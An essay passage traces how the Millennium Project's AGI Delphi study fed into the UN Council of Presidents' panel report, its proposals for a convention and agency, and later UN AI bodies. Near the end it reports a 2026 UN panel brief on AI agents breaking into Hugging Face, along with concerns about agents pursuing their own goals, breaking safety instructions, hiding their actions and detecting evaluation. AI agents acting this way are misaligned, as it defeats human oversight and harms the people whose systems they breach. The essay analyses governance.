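### The panel's instructions

Han appointed the panel, and Glenn chaired it. UNCPGA's *Quản trị Quá trình chuyển đổi sang Trí tuệ Nhân tạo* (2025), the Vietnamese edition of the panel's report, includes the terms of reference. Under these terms, five to eight experts would meet online from January 2025, present an interim report in April and have the final one ready for the Assembly's president around 1 May. The panel had nine members in the end and finished within a few weeks of that date.

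Under the terms, the report was also to stress the urgency of dealing with AGI and help mobilise the General Assembly. They even included a suggestion that a special session might be the quickest and cheapest way to start a global discussion. The panel's main recommendation had therefore appeared first in the open letter and then in the panel's own instructions. Members could have objected, and they did supply reasons of their own, but nobody had asked them whether the Assembly was the right place to begin.

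The definition of AGI in the terms is almost word for word the Millennium Project's. In its report, the panel instead defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. This definition drops the requirement that AGI can edit its own code, which the invitation to the Delphi had also left out. A reader could accept everything in the report and still see no need for the continuous audits that Glenn had argued for since 2023.

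### Who sat on it

Five of the nine members had already been part of the study. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn were among the 55, and Russell also took part in Phase 2. Glenn and Mariana Todorova, who chairs the project's Bulgarian Node, were on the study team. A sixth member, José Villalobos, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded and which had helped pay for Phase 1.

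The other three were Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

Because of this overlap, the panel can't independently confirm the study. Support from Russell for international rules in both Phase 1 and the panel's report would still be one person's opinion. But Glenn had little need to persuade Russell or Bengio that AGI was dangerous, since both had been warning about AI in public for some time.

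All nine members thought that AGI might well arrive within the decade and that the UN should lead the response. Despite the rivalry between the United States and China, Lan Xue, a senior Chinese adviser, signed the same proposals as several Western researchers, though they were all speaking for themselves and not for their governments.

### Five proposals and their closest match in the Delphi

The panel wanted a special session of the Assembly, at which governments would consider four further measures. Those four measures all have some counterpart in the Delphi, but the session does not.

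| Panel's proposal | Closest part of the Delphi | Rating | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | None | None | It comes from the open letter |
| Global AGI observatory | Monitoring for early signs of superintelligence | 59% gave it 9 or 10 | It would also track ordinary research and development |
| International certification of secure and trustworthy AGI | UN certification of national licensing procedures | 44% gave it 9 or 10 | The panel wanted to certify AGI itself |
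| UN framework convention | Compliance with a potential UN convention | 57% gave it 9 or 10 | The Delphi never asked whether there should be a convention |
| Feasibility study for a UN AGI agency | UN AGI Agency working with other bodies | 46% expected high or very high effectiveness | The panel asked only for a study |

The panel took a more careful approach to the agency than the survey had, wanting someone to find out first whether one could work. That seems the right order, given how divided the Delphi participants were. The panel also mentioned the IAEA as a possible model but warned that AGI would be far harder to govern than nuclear energy. Delphi participants had no chance to rate that model.

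The proposed convention would sort AGI systems into risk tiers. For the lower tiers, governments might agree on standards and licences. For the higher tiers, they might set up joint research facilities, similar to the secure multinational laboratories Bengio had described in Phase 1. The convention would also set "red lines" that no developer may cross and "tripwires", warning signs that would oblige governments to act. One Phase 2 participant had asked for red lines in a comment, but none of the 41 items included the idea.

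The report leaves out much more of the Delphi. It contains no rule that people must be able to switch an AGI off, which was the most popular item of all, or that an AGI must identify itself as AI. It also omits continuous audits, user logs, liability laws and the TransInstitution, which had come first among the models. Licensing appears only as one possible part of the convention.

The paper that went to the General Assembly's president in 2025 deals almost entirely with institutions, although participants had rated rules for AGI itself well above them. This emphasis is partly reasonable, since a short paper meant to persuade ambassadors to hold a meeting isn't the place to design an off-switch, and a convention could include one later.

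### What the panel cited

The report doesn't cite the Delphi. The nine numbered notes in the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), refer to, among other things, the International AI Safety Report that Bengio chaired, tests in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated, and OpenAI's advice to the US government. The Millennium Project's two reports on the study appear only in the list of publications in Glenn's biography at the back.

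The notes suggest other origins for the main ideas. For the convention, the panel cited a 2024 proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, where Villalobos is a senior fellow. For red lines, it cited an article Russell had co-written for the World Economic Forum. These citations don't prove where the ideas began, and Glenn may well have brought up the Delphi in the online meetings, but the report gives no indication that there had been a survey on the subject.

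The certification proposal is the nearest thing to the study's licensing chain, but the published text under that heading repeats an earlier paragraph about the need for "robust governance structures" and never describes any certification. The mistake appears in the English text that dw2 quotes and in the Dutch and Vietnamese translations, so the translators seem to have copied it.

Glenn's later slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), describe the system in more detail than the report does. It would identify best practices, certify the security, development and use of AGI, and verify that an AGI shares human values and doesn't deceive people. Phase 2 participants had already doubted that anyone could prove the last part.

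### From New York to the May 2026 review

In September 2025 Glenn spent a week in New York during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. According to his *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025), he and Todorova discussed with the Council how to put the recommendations into practice. The Council then had dinner with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, and they discussed AGI and the idea of an AGI working group within the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Glenn was also arranging to brief member states. In his slides two months later, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, "This may be impossible… but we have to try", and gave a three-year deadline for the whole programme.

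Others joined the campaign for a special session. The Club of Rome, known for its 1972 report on the limits to growth, asked for one in an open letter, and Fucsko (2026) argues in *A Necessary Precaution* for holding one before AGI exists.

By the time Glenn reviewed the subject for the Council in May 2026, the requests had become more modest. In 2023 he had called for a UN convention and an agency. The 2025 report called for a feasibility study on the agency. The slides in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) suggest a resolution to create a committee to carry out that study. They also propose that member states request the special session, as the Charter requires.

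Glenn also returned to national licensing, suggesting that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, bring together AGI experts to write a model licensing law that any country could adapt. This is more practical than most of the UN proposals, because a parliament can pass such a law without waiting for a treaty. On shutdown, Glenn drew on a source outside the Delphi, quoting the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut down a system that could improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act, all without human involvement.

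The slides divide AGI into three stages, which partly clears up the confusion over definitions. Early AGI matches people at a wide range of mental tasks, and Glenn noted that some think it already exists. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and might arrive in two to five years. Later AGI becomes superintelligence. The panel's report defines AGI as the first stage, while most of the study's arguments for special rules concern the second. A diplomat who heard that AGI had arrived might therefore conclude that it was too late to prepare, even though by Glenn's reckoning the stage that needed the rules was still to come.

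### What the UN did itself

Secretary-General António Guterres had already convened the UN's own experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, on 26 October 2023, less than three weeks before the Delphi opened. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), traces the plan for such a body to 2020. The members recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, among other measures. They discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that point.

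Three days after that report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create the panel and the dialogue. The UN General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under these terms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects. These reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger to governments but can't tell them how to respond.

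The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Neither body deals with military AI, and neither can inspect, license or punish anyone. The resolution doesn't mention AGI.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the Panel first met on 3 March 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, held in Geneva a few days later, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

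The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on what to prioritise. These understandings will go into a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

### How loss of control reached the agenda

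Glenn's slides of May 2026 include a pessimistic message from Bengio about the Scientific Panel. He said the Panel had no working group on AGI, though one dealt with misalignment and related safety problems. Most members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power. Bengio expected the Panel's report to mention deceptive AI but not the loss of control that might follow, because industry members and ordinary academics objected to anything hypothetical.

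*The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion piece in Fair Observer, calls the Scientific Panel "a parade without a grand marshal" and urges Guterres to make AGI the panel's main focus. But the Assembly had asked for members from every region, and people from poorer countries may have good reasons to put other problems first. The Delphi had very few participants from Africa, so its participants' interest in AGI is weak evidence that the whole world shares that priority.

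The emphasis changed within months. In the release accompanying the preliminary report, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also describes the Panel's central difficulty, which is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Millennium Project had used much the same argument for making rules before AGI exists.

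On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Three conditions could produce it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system. The Panel thought current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they had done, but it didn't predict a severe loss of control.

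An incident had apparently made the subject much harder to dismiss as hypothetical, but the politics remained difficult for anyone who wanted an international agency. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that Guterres called on world leaders the next day to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later, President Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

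### Did the study influence the UN?

The Delphi can't have prompted the Advisory Body, which Guterres convened before the survey opened. There is no sign that the Delphi influenced what the Advisory Body recommended or what governments put into the Compact, though it could have. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly recalled the Compact and five other resolutions but did not mention the Council's report, which the Assembly's president had received three months earlier. The resolution also contains none of the rules that were popular in the Delphi.

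The Scientific Panel resembles one of the 41 items, independent monitoring by a body like the UN's climate panel. That item was fairly unpopular, and it concerned compliance with rules that don't yet exist. The comparison with the climate panel was also common in 2023, so the Advisory Body could have thought of it without the study. The Scientific Panel's September brief also draws on aviation and medicine for methods of managing risk, as several Delphi participants did, but most people would think of these examples first.

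A connection through individual people is more plausible. Tallinn was one of the 55 and a member of the Advisory Body, and Bengio served on Glenn's panel before joining the UN's. Either could have passed on something from the study, but both had their own well-known opinions about AI, and no document shows them citing the Delphi at the UN.

The project wanted the Scientific Panel to have a working group on AGI. Glenn raised this at the dinner with Baerbock, and a member of the panel's staff told him there was interest in working together. Eight months later, Bengio reported that there was no such group, and Glenn put the request back on his list.

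The study's effect on the Council of Presidents is easier to see. Glenn spoke to the Council a few months after publishing the results, his project's definition went into the terms of reference, and the special session he had requested became the panel's main proposal. But most of what reached the Council was Glenn's own programme, and he had formed much of it before anyone rated an item in the study.

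### The book, the scenarios and the 2026 report

The Millennium Project published the survey results in a report in April 2024 and again that September in *State of the Future 20.0*, a 555-page overview of world problems. The results also make up a large part of Glenn's 2025 book, which includes a foreword by Ben Goertzel, a comparison of the answers with those of AI systems, and a chapter on unresolved issues. The report of August 2026 uses the study again. All four publications draw on the same answers from late 2023, so a finding that appears in several of them, such as the off-switch rule, should be counted as one result.

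The Phase 3 scenarios differ because they describe consequences. They can help a government notice a problem it hadn't considered, such as an agency being set up after the systems it should license already exist. They provide no further evidence about how many people support a rule or whether the rule would work.

The publications and the UN activities also add to each other's authority. The panel's report lists the study among Glenn's qualifications to chair the panel. The book's publicity, which SAFN reproduced, lists the chairmanship among his qualifications to write about the study, alongside praise from Lan Xue, a member of the panel.
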